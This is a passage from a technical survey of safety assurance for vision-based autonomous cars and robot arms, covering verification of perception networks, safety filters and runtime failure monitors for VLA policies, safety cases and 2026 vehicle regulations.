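The proof covers only images the generator can produce, which is a narrower set than the images a camera could record. The generator learned from 10,000 simulated images of one 200-metre stretch of runway. The researchers had also reduced the original colour images from 200 by 360 pixels to 8 by 16 in greyscale, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024). The property, staying on the runway, is also weaker than the one Boeing wanted. It allows an offset of 10 metres, while *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) gives Boeing's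 main requirement as 1.5 metres.

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) kept the full-size images and replaced both the camera and the network with measured error probabilities. They counted how often TaxiNet mistook one position or heading for another on 11,108 images. For instance, when the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the estimate was right 67.5% of the time. They then used these probabilities in a simplified model of the aircraft to calculate its chance of leaving the taxiway.

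The result is a probability, and it assumes that the images are representative and that conditions don't change. The model also draws a new error at each step, whereas a shadow across a real taxiway could cause the same error many times in a row.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) showed how much the first assumption matters by splitting the images into bright and dark ones. Over 40 steps from a good starting position, the worst-case probability of straying too far from the centreline was 3.0% in bright light and 55.1% in the dark. Pooling the images gave 30.7%, which is far too high for bright light and far too low for the dark.

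### Emergency braking from small images

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) have since used an image generator in place of the camera to analyse a simple driving task. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* considers a car that must stop before a stationary obstacle, using images of 32 by 32 pixels. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With a generator of grey images, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 38% undecided.

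No controller could have prevented most of those failures. From nearly a third of the starting states, the car cannot stop in time even at the model's maximum braking of 7.9 metres per second squared.

Akinwande and colleagues built a generator for colour images that also takes physical quantities such as lighting as inputs, so the proof covers a stated range of conditions. They have settled over 80% of the cells so far. But no formal result connects either generator to a real camera, and both were trained on simulated images.

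Scale is the other obstacle. The grey version took 1,043 hours on a powerful graphics processor, yet its resolution was so low that, with a 90-degree camera view, each pixel would cover almost 2 metres at a range of 30 metres, several times the width of a pedestrian. Networks that use attention, the central mechanism in VLA models, are even harder to verify. In ten hours, the researchers verified 120 cells for a network without attention and 10 for a larger one with it. The larger network had 1.7 million parameters, while VLA models often have billions.

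### Filters around VLA models

Nobody has to analyse a VLA model's parameters to put a safety filter after it. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes earlier barrier-function filters that keep a VLA-controlled arm from colliding with objects or enforce rules that depend on what an object is. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) extends the idea from a single action to an action chunk. Its condition for each step is

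$$B(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,B(s_t)$$

where $B$ is the safety margin. If $\gamma$ is 0.2 and the gripper is 10 centimetres from the limit, the margin may fall to 8 centimetres at the next step and 6.4 at the one after. Checking the whole chunk can reveal a coming violation while a small correction is still enough.

These filters guarantee only the limits that engineers can express mathematically. "Stay 5 centimetres from the shelf" is easy to write as a function of position, but "don't spill" is not. Some researchers therefore train models to learn the safe set from images. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) shows a learned filter that kept a robot from spilling the contents of a bag but also stopped it from lifting the bag. The paper attributes such behaviour partly to training on safe-or-unsafe labels, which give the filter little warning until the last moment.

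A filter can also make the policy it corrects less reliable. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that each correction may move the robot away from the situations in its demonstrations, much as the policy's own mistakes do. The paper's remedy is to collect more diverse demonstrations.

For both cars and arms, the hardest error to include in a proof is a missed object. A bound of 3 metres on the distance to the car in front is useful only if the software has detected that car. If it misses a pedestrian, there is no distance estimate to correct and no margin for a filter to maintain. A contract for a city street would therefore need a clause such as "detects every pedestrian within 50 metres". Lane keeping and taxiing largely avoid this problem because the line to follow is always there. So does an arm working around fixed equipment whose position engineers have measured. On a city street,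 a proof can establish how good the detector must be, but engineers still have to test whether it is that good.

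## Detecting failure while the machine is moving

Engineers can't test a detector on every street or prove that it will find every pedestrian, so they often add a runtime monitor that looks for signs of failure during operation. Tesla's software for detecting degraded cameras is one example. A monitor computes a score from some signal in the system and triggers a response if the score passes a threshold. Most published experiments on learned policies use robot arms, because researchers can safely let an arm fail hundreds of times.

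### What monitors read

Suppose a robot arm is moving a cup to a shelf. A monitor might measure how much the camera images differ from familiar ones, which engineers call out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. It might instead use the policy's hidden states, the numbers the network computes between the image and the action. It could also compare proposed actions. If the policy generates ten action chunks from the same image and they lead to ten different places, its estimate of the shelf's position is probably poor. Engineers can also train several copies of a network and measure how far their outputs differ, although copies trained on the same data may all make the same mistake.

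Physical measurements don't depend on the network. *Physical AI* gives the examples of checking whether a cap has turned or whether a vial has moved with the gripper. Rising motor torque with little movement may mean something has jammed.

A robot can fail by moving erratically or by smoothly repeating something useless. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore proposes Sentinel, a monitor that combines a test for erratic actions with a vision-language model that checks whether the task is progressing. Using both catches more kinds of failure, but their false alarms can add up.

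Most of these signals describe what has already happened. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) instead scores an action chunk before the robot carries it out. It trains a vision network, separate from the policy, to tell whether an image comes from a successful or a failed attempt. A second network then predicts how the first one's internal summary of the scene will change if the robot executes the chunk. On a real arm, the combined monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) was 71% for folding cloth, 80% for picking up cubes and 90% for stacking plates.

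A monitor has to work quickly while the machine is moving, which limits the signals it can use. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the policy alone took 67 milliseconds to produce a chunk of actions, and checking the chunk added 14 milliseconds. A monitor that needed many sample chunks from the policy took 224 milliseconds in total.

### Unusual inputs that cause no trouble

An unusual input does not always lead to failure. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) ran the OpenVLA model on ten simulated tasks after changing the camera position, lighting, instruction or other conditions. The model succeeded in 751 of the 1,400 altered runs. It failed in 27.5% of runs with rearranged objects and 77.5% of runs with a moved camera.

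The OOD detector, which uses the first image and the instruction, flagged 85% of the altered runs and only 6% of the familiar ones. But of the 1,184 altered runs it flagged, only 604 failed, so a robot that refused to start whenever the detector flagged a run would have skipped 580 tasks it could have completed. The detector also missed 45 altered runs that failed.

VLA-Scope therefore has a second stage that estimates the risk of failure as the robot moves. It combines the type of change, a running average of the model's hidden states, and 14 measurements of the robot's actions, such as how abruptly the arm's commands change. After 60 actions, the estimated risk was above 50% in 71% of the runs that later failed and in 13% of those that later succeeded. Some of the runs that later failed still looked ordinary at that point. In one, the arm was making small movements, then hardly moved for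 about 110 actions and did not finish the task within the limit of 220.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, require two warnings so that harmless novelty alone doesn't raise an alarm. The first comes from a network trained to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on inputs from successful runs. It copies badly on unfamiliar inputs, so its error measures how unusual an input is. The second comes from scatter among the policy's sampled actions. Two tight groups are fine, since the robot might go either left or right around an obstacle, but widely scattered actions suggest trouble.

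Across five tasks, two of them on real robots, an alarm that required both warnings caught 91% of failures and falsely flagged 35% of successful runs. An alarm that accepted either warning caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs, which makes it nearly useless.

### SAFE and its threshold

*SAFE* (2025) reads the hidden states of a vision-language-action model. Its researchers noticed that, in some simulated tests, these states moved into a similar region whenever the robot was failing, even in different tasks. They trained a small network $g$ on successful and failed runs, labelled only by their final outcome. One version adds up its outputs as the run goes on:

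$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big)$$

Here $e_\tau$ is the hidden state at step $\tau$, and $\sigma$ squeezes each output into the range from 0 to 1. The calculation takes less than a millisecond. The monitor raises an alarm when

$$s_t > \mu_t + h_t$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful runs at step $t$ and $h_t$ is a margin. Conformal prediction sets the margin so that no more than a chosen share $\alpha$ of new successful runs should ever cross the line, provided that they resemble the calibration runs.

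The researchers used ROC-AUC to measure how well the score separates failures from successes. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50%. On simulated tasks that the monitor had not trained on, the version above averaged 78%. They then collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks on a real arm. No monitor scored above 64% on the held-out tasks. The researchers suggest that failures in these more varied tasks have less in common. In Zhu and colleagues' simulated tests, VLA-Scope scored 85% after 60 actions, compared with 81% for SAFE.

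Conformal prediction limits how often a monitor raises false alarms, but not how often it misses failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy the method's guarantee. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also points out that the guarantee covers only successful runs in familiar conditions, but a robot most needs its monitor in unfamiliar ones.

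### Thresholds that fail in new conditions

*SAFE* set its thresholds on familiar tasks and tested them on new ones. In three of five benchmarks, the monitor raised more false alarms than the chosen limit. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap with a similar monitor. Its threshold should have flagged 5% of successful runs, but it flagged 26.5% on held-out tasks.

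A score can still rank runs well when this happens. If a new kitchen raises every run's score by the same amount, failures still score higher than successes and ROC-AUC doesn't change, but many more successes cross the old threshold.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare SAFE for such changes. They added distracting objects to scenes, reworded instructions and ran the robot again, then used these runs to train the monitor and set its threshold. They judged the result by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught, and averaged it over a range of thresholds. F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81 on a real arm running the π0-FAST model, and from 0.41 to 0.54 with π0.

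These gains look less impressive beside a monitor that always predicts failure. Because more than half of the test runs failed, that monitor had an F1 score of 0.77 for π0-FAST and 0.73 for π0. SAFECAST beat it for π0-FAST but scored lower for π0 at every reported threshold. The comparison is a little unfair because F1 gives no credit for correctly predicting success, but it shows that SAFECAST was far from catching most of π0's failures.

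The monitor generally did worse when Rajaprakash and colleagues pooled all their variations, including new lighting and table textures, than when they used only distractors and reworded instructions. They acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee and that the monitor may still fail under unseen changes.

### How many alarms are right

Test sets for monitors contain many failures, but a robot in service should fail rarely. Suppose that 1% of attempts fail, and that a monitor catches 95% of failures and falsely alarms on 5% of good attempts. In 10,000 attempts there are 100 failures, of which it catches 95. It also raises 495 false alarms in the 9,900 good attempts. The share of alarms that are right is

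$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{95}{95+495} \approx 16\%$$

If the developer improves the robot until only 0.1% of attempts fail, the share of alarms that are correct drops to about 2%, although the monitor works as well as before. In a test where half of the attempts fail, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

Repeated checking makes false alarms more common. By the sixtieth action in Zhu and colleagues' tests, the risk score had crossed 50% at least once in 84% of the failed attempts and 51% of the successful ones. If the robot had stopped at the first crossing, 59% of its stops would have been in attempts that would otherwise have failed. If only 1% of attempts failed and the two rates stayed the same, that share would drop below 2%.

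Whether this matters depends on what an alarm costs. *Physical AI* recommends reporting false stops per operating hour, which is easier to judge than a percentage. A robot that makes 60 attempts an hour with a 5% false-alarm rate stops for no reason about three times an hour. If $p$ is the share of attempts that fail, $S$ the average saving per failure and $C$ the cost of a false alarm, the monitor pays for itself only while its false-alarm rate is below

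$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{S}{C}$$

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this formula to simulated robots that stop and restart after an alarm. They assumed that a reset was equivalent to ten times the running time of a typical successful attempt. With 13.7% of attempts failing, a perfect detector that caught every failure at the first step would save the equivalent of about 0.23 resets per failure, and each false alarm would waste about 1.24. The limit on the false-alarm rate is then about 2.9%. Across the two strong policies, the limit for a perfect detector ranged from 2.0% to 3.3%, and no real monitor they tested was shown to reduce overall losses. One monitor did reduce them slightly when they weakened a policy so that 34% of its attempts failed.

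The example includes only time and resets. If each failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, and stopping immediately prevented that damage, the limit would rise to about 14%. For a robot that might injure somebody, many false alarms could be worth accepting, as long as the people around it don't respond by switching the monitor off.

### Alarms that come too late

To find out how long a failing robot could still recover, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the simulator's state throughout each run, then tried different responses from the saved points. In 52 of 66 failures, carrying on did not give an even chance of success from any saved point. A fixed recovery routine, in which the robot paused, backed away and tried again, gave that chance at some point in 33 of the 66. The last such point typically came at step 64 of 220. A monitor that measured the time since the arm last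 made progress raised its alarm at step 133 on average.

The same recovery routine could also do harm. In 50 of 51 failures with one weakened policy, there was some point at which carrying on had an even chance of success. The recovery routine had an even chance at some point in only 43 of them.

Standard scores can hide late alarms because simulated runs usually end as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed runs continue to the time limit. In Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' data, a rule that only counted elapsed steps separated failures from successes perfectly, though it detected nothing useful. SAFE avoided this problem in its simulated tests by comparing runs of each task over the same length of time.

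There are still few results from real robots on how early a monitor can detect failure. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor that caught 8 of 11 failures on a stove task, with one false alarm in 8 successes. Its alarms came a median of two seconds before the operator ended the attempt. Two seconds is enough to stop an arm, but an operator may end an attempt well after a cup has begun to slip, so the alarm could still come too late.

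Early detection is valuable when recovery works. *Physical AI* gives the example of a task with 50 stages, each of which succeeds 98% of the time. The whole task succeeds only 36% of the time. If the robot detects 90% of failures and recovers from 80% of those, the success rate per stage becomes

$$0.98 + 0.02\times0.9\times0.8 = 0.9944$$

and the whole task succeeds 76% of the time. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports similar rates on a real packing task, where the system detected 15 of 18 failures and recovered from 13, with no false triggers in 40 trials. Each check took about 0.2 seconds.

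### A simpler checker with a veto

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and a pedestrian is in its path 30 metres ahead. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 16 metres to stop, so the brakes must come on within one second, and only an automatic response is that fast.

One safeguard is a checker, a simple program that examines each path the main planner proposes. If the path passes too close to an obstacle or leaves too little room to brake, the checker rejects it and substitutes a simple manoeuvre, usually braking in the lane. The check can take milliseconds. Engineers can specify and test its few rules about distance and speed much more thoroughly than a large network.

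The checker's data matters more than its speed, because a checker that relies on the planner's object list can't detect a pedestrian missing from that list. A better design gives the checker its own data, such as raw lidar points, and has it brake for anything solid in the path without classifying it. This checker depends less on training examples, but it may also brake for a plastic bag or a cloud of steam.

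A checker also enforces only the rules it contains. When Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, the road ahead may well have been clear, so a checker that tested only for collisions could have approved the manoeuvre.

### A safety critic used in training

A safety critic replaces written rules with a network that learns to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current position. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, train one to approximate

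$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{t\ge 0}\,\gamma^t\,\ell(s_t)$$

where $\ell(s_t)$ is the safety margin at step $t$, negative when the robot breaks a safety limit, and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and gives later steps less weight. The formula takes the worst margin along each possible future, then chooses the policy for which that worst margin is best. If $V$ is negative, every option leads to a violation.

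ShieldVLA uses the critic to switch between two objectives during training. While the critic rates the policy's action as safe, training rewards progress on the task. Otherwise, training drops the task objective and pushes the policy towards actions the critic rates as safer. The finished robot runs without the critic, so ShieldVLA can't monitor the policy in service or intervene if it goes wrong.

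It reduced the penalty for safety violations by 21% to 74% in five simulated tasks, compared with SafeVLA, an earlier training method. In the hardest manipulation task, the share of runs that reached the goal without any violation rose from 34% to 45%, so more than half still missed the goal or had a violation.

A similar critic could run during operation and hand control to a recovery policy when $V$ falls close to zero. It would respond fast enough in many cases, but because it would estimate $V$ from camera images, glare that hid a hot pan from the policy would probably hide it from the critic too.

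### Pulling over, calling for help and handing over

An automated driving system with a fault can move to a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside. At 108 km/h, slowing gently at 2 metres per second squared takes 15 seconds and 225 metres, and the car may also have to change lanes, so it needs working perception for most of that time. If the fault is in the main cameras or computer, a separate backup has to take over. A car that can't detect the shoulder may have to brake in its lane, using its inertial sensors and the last path it classified as clear. Even with working sensors, pulling over can be wrong if the software has misinterpreted the situation, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

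In remote assistance, a person studies the car's video and answers a question, such as whether a police officer is waving the car through. The car usually keeps control of the steering and brakes. The person may need ten seconds or more to open the video, understand the scene and reply, so the car must already be stopped or moving slowly somewhere safe. A person can correct the car's misreading of a clear image, such as one of a patrol car weaving across the lanes, but can do little with an image full of glare. The car must also detect that it needs help. In the school-bus cases, the software had chosen to drive on, and there might have been nothing to trigger a request for help.

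Many cars may need human help at once. Suppose a power cut puts out a city's traffic lights and 1,000 cars each need 30 seconds of attention from a team of 50 people. The last car waits about ten minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction.

Driver assistance relies on a human driver, who can often see what the cameras have missed. But the driver must be watching, and a warning just before impact comes too late. Drivers also take warnings less seriously when the monitor raises many false alarms. Handing control to the driver works better for problems that develop slowly, such as thickening fog, provided that the monitor detects them early.

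### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is a reasonable default for a slow robot arm or a car on a quiet street, but on a freeway it creates a new hazard. A driver who comes round a bend at 108 km/h and sees a stopped robotaxi 80 metres ahead will hit it at about 79 km/h if she takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the robotaxi can still follow its lane, it may be safer for it to continue slowly with its hazard lights on until it reaches a shoulder or an exit.

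A walking robot can't just freeze, because it stays upright by moving. If its centre of mass is a metre above its feet and its joints lock when it is leaning 2 degrees off balance, it will topple past 45 degrees in about 1.2 seconds. Instead of freezing, it should finish the step, put both feet down and crouch. To do that, its balance controller must keep working after the policy that interprets images has failed. Figure's humanoid already runs balance on a separate, faster network, which makes this possible.

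The right response to a failure in a robot arm depends on what the arm is holding or touching. An arm holding a pan of boiling water may drop it if the power is cut, so it should keep its grip and lower the pan slowly. If the arm is pressing somebody's hand against a shelf, locking its joints may keep the hand trapped, so it should back away at once. A monitor that only signals "failure" doesn't distinguish these cases, and the camera that normally would may be the part that has failed. A force sensor in the wrist can help, because a trapped hand pushes back against the gripper in a way that a pan in mid-air does not.

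## The safety case: linking test results to a claim about the whole system

A company may have shown that its detector finds 99% of the pedestrians in a test set, but it wants to claim that its cars rarely harm anyone. The test result is a share of the people in a set of images, while harm is measured per kilometre or per hour. To estimate the rate of harm from the test result, engineers need to know how often the cars meet pedestrians, how the missed detections cluster and whether the planner responds to detections. A safety case sets out these steps so that an outsider can check them.

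Salay and colleagues describe an earlier template for safety cases. Its sample claims included that the car would have no more than 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector would correctly identify traffic lights in 87% of images. The template did not connect the detector's errors to the crash rate.

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Salay and colleagues want every step between claims to be deductive, so that if the lower claims are true, the upper one must be. The uncertainty then lies in the lowest claims, where engineers generalise from test results.

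### From a collision limit to a limit on missed frames

Their template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), splits the rate of each type of collision into three factors:

$$r_{\text{crash}} = r_{\text{enc}} \times P(M\mid \text{enc}) \times P(\text{crash}\mid M)$$

Here $r_{\text{enc}}$ is the number of dangerous encounters per kilometre and $M$ is a pattern of perception errors that could cause a crash. In the paper's example, a car travelling at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car, and a lidar detector processes ten frames a second. The tracker drops the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and the moving car then speeds up as if the road were clear. In the worst case, with the stopped car 19.65 metres ahead, 0.48 seconds of acceleration makes a collision unavoidable. That is five more frames, so the dangerous pattern is at least 14 misses in an approach of up to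 55 frames.

The table starts from a hypothetical developer's limit of one collision of this type per 10 million kilometres, because Salay and colleagues don't set one. It works down from there using their figures for the other steps.

| Step | Value | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Collision limit | 1 per 10 million km | This is an acceptable share of the car's total risk |
| Encounters | 2 per km | There is a stopped car at every junction, and junctions are 500 m apart |
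| Chance of a crash after 14 misses | 1 | Every such pattern causes a crash, which is pessimistic |
| Chance of 14 misses per encounter | At most 1 in 20 million | The tracker, planner and brakes work as designed, and every detected car has the right position and speed |
| Missed frames | At most 4.2% | Misses are independent, and the test frames resemble those in use |

The last value comes from solving

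$$\sum_{l=14}^{55}\binom{55}{l}\,p^l(1-p)^{55-l} \le 5\times10^{-8}$$

for the miss rate $p$. The detector can miss the stopped car in about one frame in 24, which is a surprisingly loose requirement for such a strict limit. It is loose because the tracker fills short gaps and because 14 independent misses in one approach would be extraordinary bad luck.

The detector that Salay and colleagues tested missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames. In crowded scenes the miss rate was 4.5%, but they had only 67 such frames, so allowing for sampling error, the rate could be as high as 11%. Combining the results for both kinds of scene gave an upper limit of $2.2\times10^{-7}$ collisions per frame, which at ten frames a second is one collision every 126 hours, or every 5,000 kilometres. This limit is pessimistic and is not a prediction. Almost 90% of it comes from the crowded scenes, so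 collecting more crowded frames would be the easiest way to improve it.

The weakest assumption is that the detector's misses are independent from frame to frame. Suppose that one stopped car in 10,000, perhaps a low trailer with a boat on it, looks so unusual that the detector misses it in every frame. The share of missed frames rises by only 0.01 percentage points, but the self-driving car now has a collision every 5,000 kilometres, which is 2,000 times the allowed rate. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that unusual cars need a different calculation. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than one stopped car in 20 million in every frame, engineers would need to test it on about 60 million different stopped cars without one such miss.

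The tree also needs a branch for every other hazard. Salay and colleagues suggest using a US list of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and treating the other 0.6% as the remaining risk. But that list describes how human drivers crash, and robotaxis also make different mistakes, such as several of them entering closed lanes at once.

### AMLAS and the lane-centring case study

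Engineers still have to turn a limit on missed frames into instructions for the people who collect data and train the network. The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers this work. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. Engineers define what the component does within the system, write its safety requirements, justify the data, justify the training, verify the trained model on new data, and check that it still meets the requirements once installed. They fill in a template argument at each stage, and may have to return to an earlier stage if one fails.

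The first stage matters because the same output can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a detector that correctly reads a sign meant for vehicles leaving a motorway but misjudges the sign's location, so the car stops on the main carriageway. The method mainly covers networks that are trained on labelled examples and then left unchanged. It does not focus on generative models, such as the language models inside vision-language-action (VLA) systems.

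*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) considers a car that uses a camera to stay in its lane on a US highway at 31 metres per second. The top-level requirement is that the car leaves its safe area less than once in 100 million hours, which is about 11 billion kilometres at that speed. No developer could drive far enough to show this, so the paper breaks the requirement into smaller ones that engineers can test.

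One limit is that the error in the car's estimated sideways position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. From this and related limits, Shahbeigi and colleagues derived requirements for the network, including recall above 91.0% and precision above 99.5%. They proposed repeating the process for each set of conditions, such as sun or rain, until the sets cover the whole operational design domain.

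The numbers in this chain are less secure than they look. The researchers' model of how errors persist from frame to frame required an accuracy of at least 97.3%. They lowered this to 88.9% after considering other safeguards in the car and the results of validation. The lower threshold allows four times as many errors, and the paper doesn't calculate how much the safeguards contribute. It also limits the mean squared error of the lane positions to "0.66 m", although a squared error is measured in square metres. A limit of 0.66 square metres would permit a typical error of 81 centimetres, which is more than the original requirement allows.

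Still, a reviewer can find these problems because the paper records where each threshold came from. Shahbeigi and colleagues also recognise that no probability, however low, makes a fault acceptable if it recurs whenever the same input does. For example, the network might always misread one kind of road marking. Engineers have to remove such faults, and if they find one in validation, they have to repeat the safety process.

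### Gaps that remain

Even a flawless safety argument depends on a statement of what the car should do, and for driving that statement is incomplete. Burton, Habli and Lawton (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, call this incompleteness the semantic gap. Requirements such as "stop for a stopped car" and "brake for pedestrians" don't specify the details, so the system learns them from training examples.

The safety argument itself is also uncertain. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), drawing on earlier work by Burton, traces this uncertainty to an environment that is unpredictable, complex and only partly known. The resulting doubt about whether a claim is true is part of the remaining risk, so developers have to keep monitoring cars in service. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) compare AI systems with conventional safety-critical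 ones and conclude that a combination of extended methods "may go some way" towards closing the gaps.

### When the system is one network

Engineers can't apply the 4.2% limit to an end-to-end model because it has no list of detected cars. They can keep the top of the tree, including the limit on collisions and the number of encounters. But the claim below it becomes "the car fails to brake for a stopped car at most once in 20 million approaches", which they have to test directly.

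This again takes about 60 million approaches without a failure. At five and a half seconds each, they add up to about 92,000 hours of driving, which 1,000 simulators running in real time could complete in four days. That much testing is manageable, but the whole claim now depends on the simulator's images and physics being realistic enough.

Retraining an end-to-end model also means rechecking every branch of the safety case, because any behaviour may have changed. When engineers replace the detector in ISCaP, by contrast, they need to recalculate only the bottom claims, and the results carry upwards automatically.

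In October 2026 Japan asked a UN working group to consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, Japan was concerned that investigators can't easily see how such a system reached a decision, reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of a crash. End-to-end systems are on the agenda for the group's meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December.

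### What the standards require

The main car standards divide the work by type of problem. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a camera that stops sending images or a software bug that corrupts them. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it. These ratings determine the hazard's level, from A to D. Level D, which applies to unintended airbag deployment, requires the most rigorous development. Hazards that require no special safety measures are rated QM, for quality management.

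A working camera that can't distinguish a pedestrian in glare has no fault in this sense. ISO 21448 covers such cases, where the system works as designed but performs too poorly to be safe. It also covers foreseeable misuse. Developers must look for conditions that trigger these hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, and set targets for simulation and road tests.

Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, show why a company can't rely on the first standard alone. They analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable highways. The perception software might wrongly classify a road as suitable. The fault analysis rated this hazard QM because the driver was still responsible for the car. But when they analysed the same error under ISO 21448, they found that it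 could cause severe injuries and that the remaining risk needed further work.

ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on AI components in road vehicles and is meant to complement ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. UL 4600, first published in the United States in 2020, covers the complete autonomous product. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it, and lists topics that the developer must either address or give a reason for omitting. It doesn't set a minimum level of driving performance. A company that follows all four standards must still argue that the collision limit it chose is low enough.

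### Factory arms and home robots

For an industrial robot arm, engineers can often avoid making any claim about the learned policy. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and the workplaces around them. One of its methods is to stop the arm before a person can reach it. In simplified form, the necessary separation is

$$S = v_h(t_r+t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + m$$

where $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ is the robot's, $t_r$ is the time before braking starts, $t_s$ is the time to stop, $d_s$ is the stopping distance and $m$ is a margin for measurement error. If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm moving at 1 metre per second, which reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3 over 15 centimetres, a margin of 20 centimetres makes $S$ about 1.1 metres. A conventional scanner and a safety-rated stop can enforce this whatever the policy outputs.

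Another method is to limit speed and force so that contact doesn't injure anyone. This suits an arm bolted to a bench among trained adults, with known tools and no hot liquids. A home robot that helps someone out of a chair can't stay 1.1 metres away from them. Limiting its speed and force also doesn't protect a child if the robot is holding a kettle over them, and the standard's contact limits come from research on adults.

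A humanoid can also fall, especially if someone cuts its power. If a 60-kilogram robot topples and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, it releases about 470 joules, compared with about 0.6 joules of kinetic energy in a 5-kilogram arm moving at half a metre per second. ISO has been working on a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that actively balance. Even for these industrial robots, the safety case has to cover the balance controller, and in a home it also has to cover what the robot picks up.

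### Who checks the evidence

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted two matching sets of rules for automated driving. Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, including EU members and Japan (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). Global Technical Regulation 26 is for a group that includes the United States, Canada and China, and each country must decide whether to put it into domestic law.

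Both require an audited safety management system and a safety case supported by simulation, track tests and road tests. The manufacturer must show that the car is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". After launch, the manufacturer must report serious events promptly and submit safety data every year. The rules are also written on the assumption that the software doesn't learn on its own while the car is in use, so the version on the road has been tested.

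The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on these documents and processes than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The national authorities who review the evidence therefore have a lot of discretion. Under proposed guidance, each manufacturer would explain how it had determined what a competent and careful driver would achieve, so it would help define the standard it has to meet. According to a British paper from September 2026, some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching instructions for assessing them. Because countries recognise one another's approvals, cars approved after a lenient review in one country could be allowed on the roads in many others.

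Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July and gives countries six months to object. The regulation can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, and only if no more than a fifth of the countries object.

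The EU already has its own approval rules for automated driving. The rules, published on EUR-Lex, require authorities to assess the manufacturer's safety management, its coverage of relevant traffic scenarios and the validity of its simulations. Manufacturers must also report data from cars in use. Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to adopt Regulation 185 soon.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines technical approval, a separate authorisation for self-driving and checks once vehicles are in use. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation opened in June, contains draft safety principles to guide the minister who decides whether a vehicle qualifies.

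China also requires approval in advance. Under a pilot scheme that began in 2023, manufacturers test their cars and assess their safety, and technical bodies chosen by the industry ministry review the plans and results. The ministry gave its first conditional approvals, for two Level 3 models, in December 2025.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards for equipment such as brakes and lights, and no federal approval is required before sale. NHTSA mostly acts afterwards, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. Some states, including California, also require permits for self-driving vehicles.

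Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the US administration is working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave. NHTSA intends to base them on objective, repeatable tests, which are a very different kind of evidence from a safety case. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance and may add a chapter on safety cases, but comments are open until July 2027.

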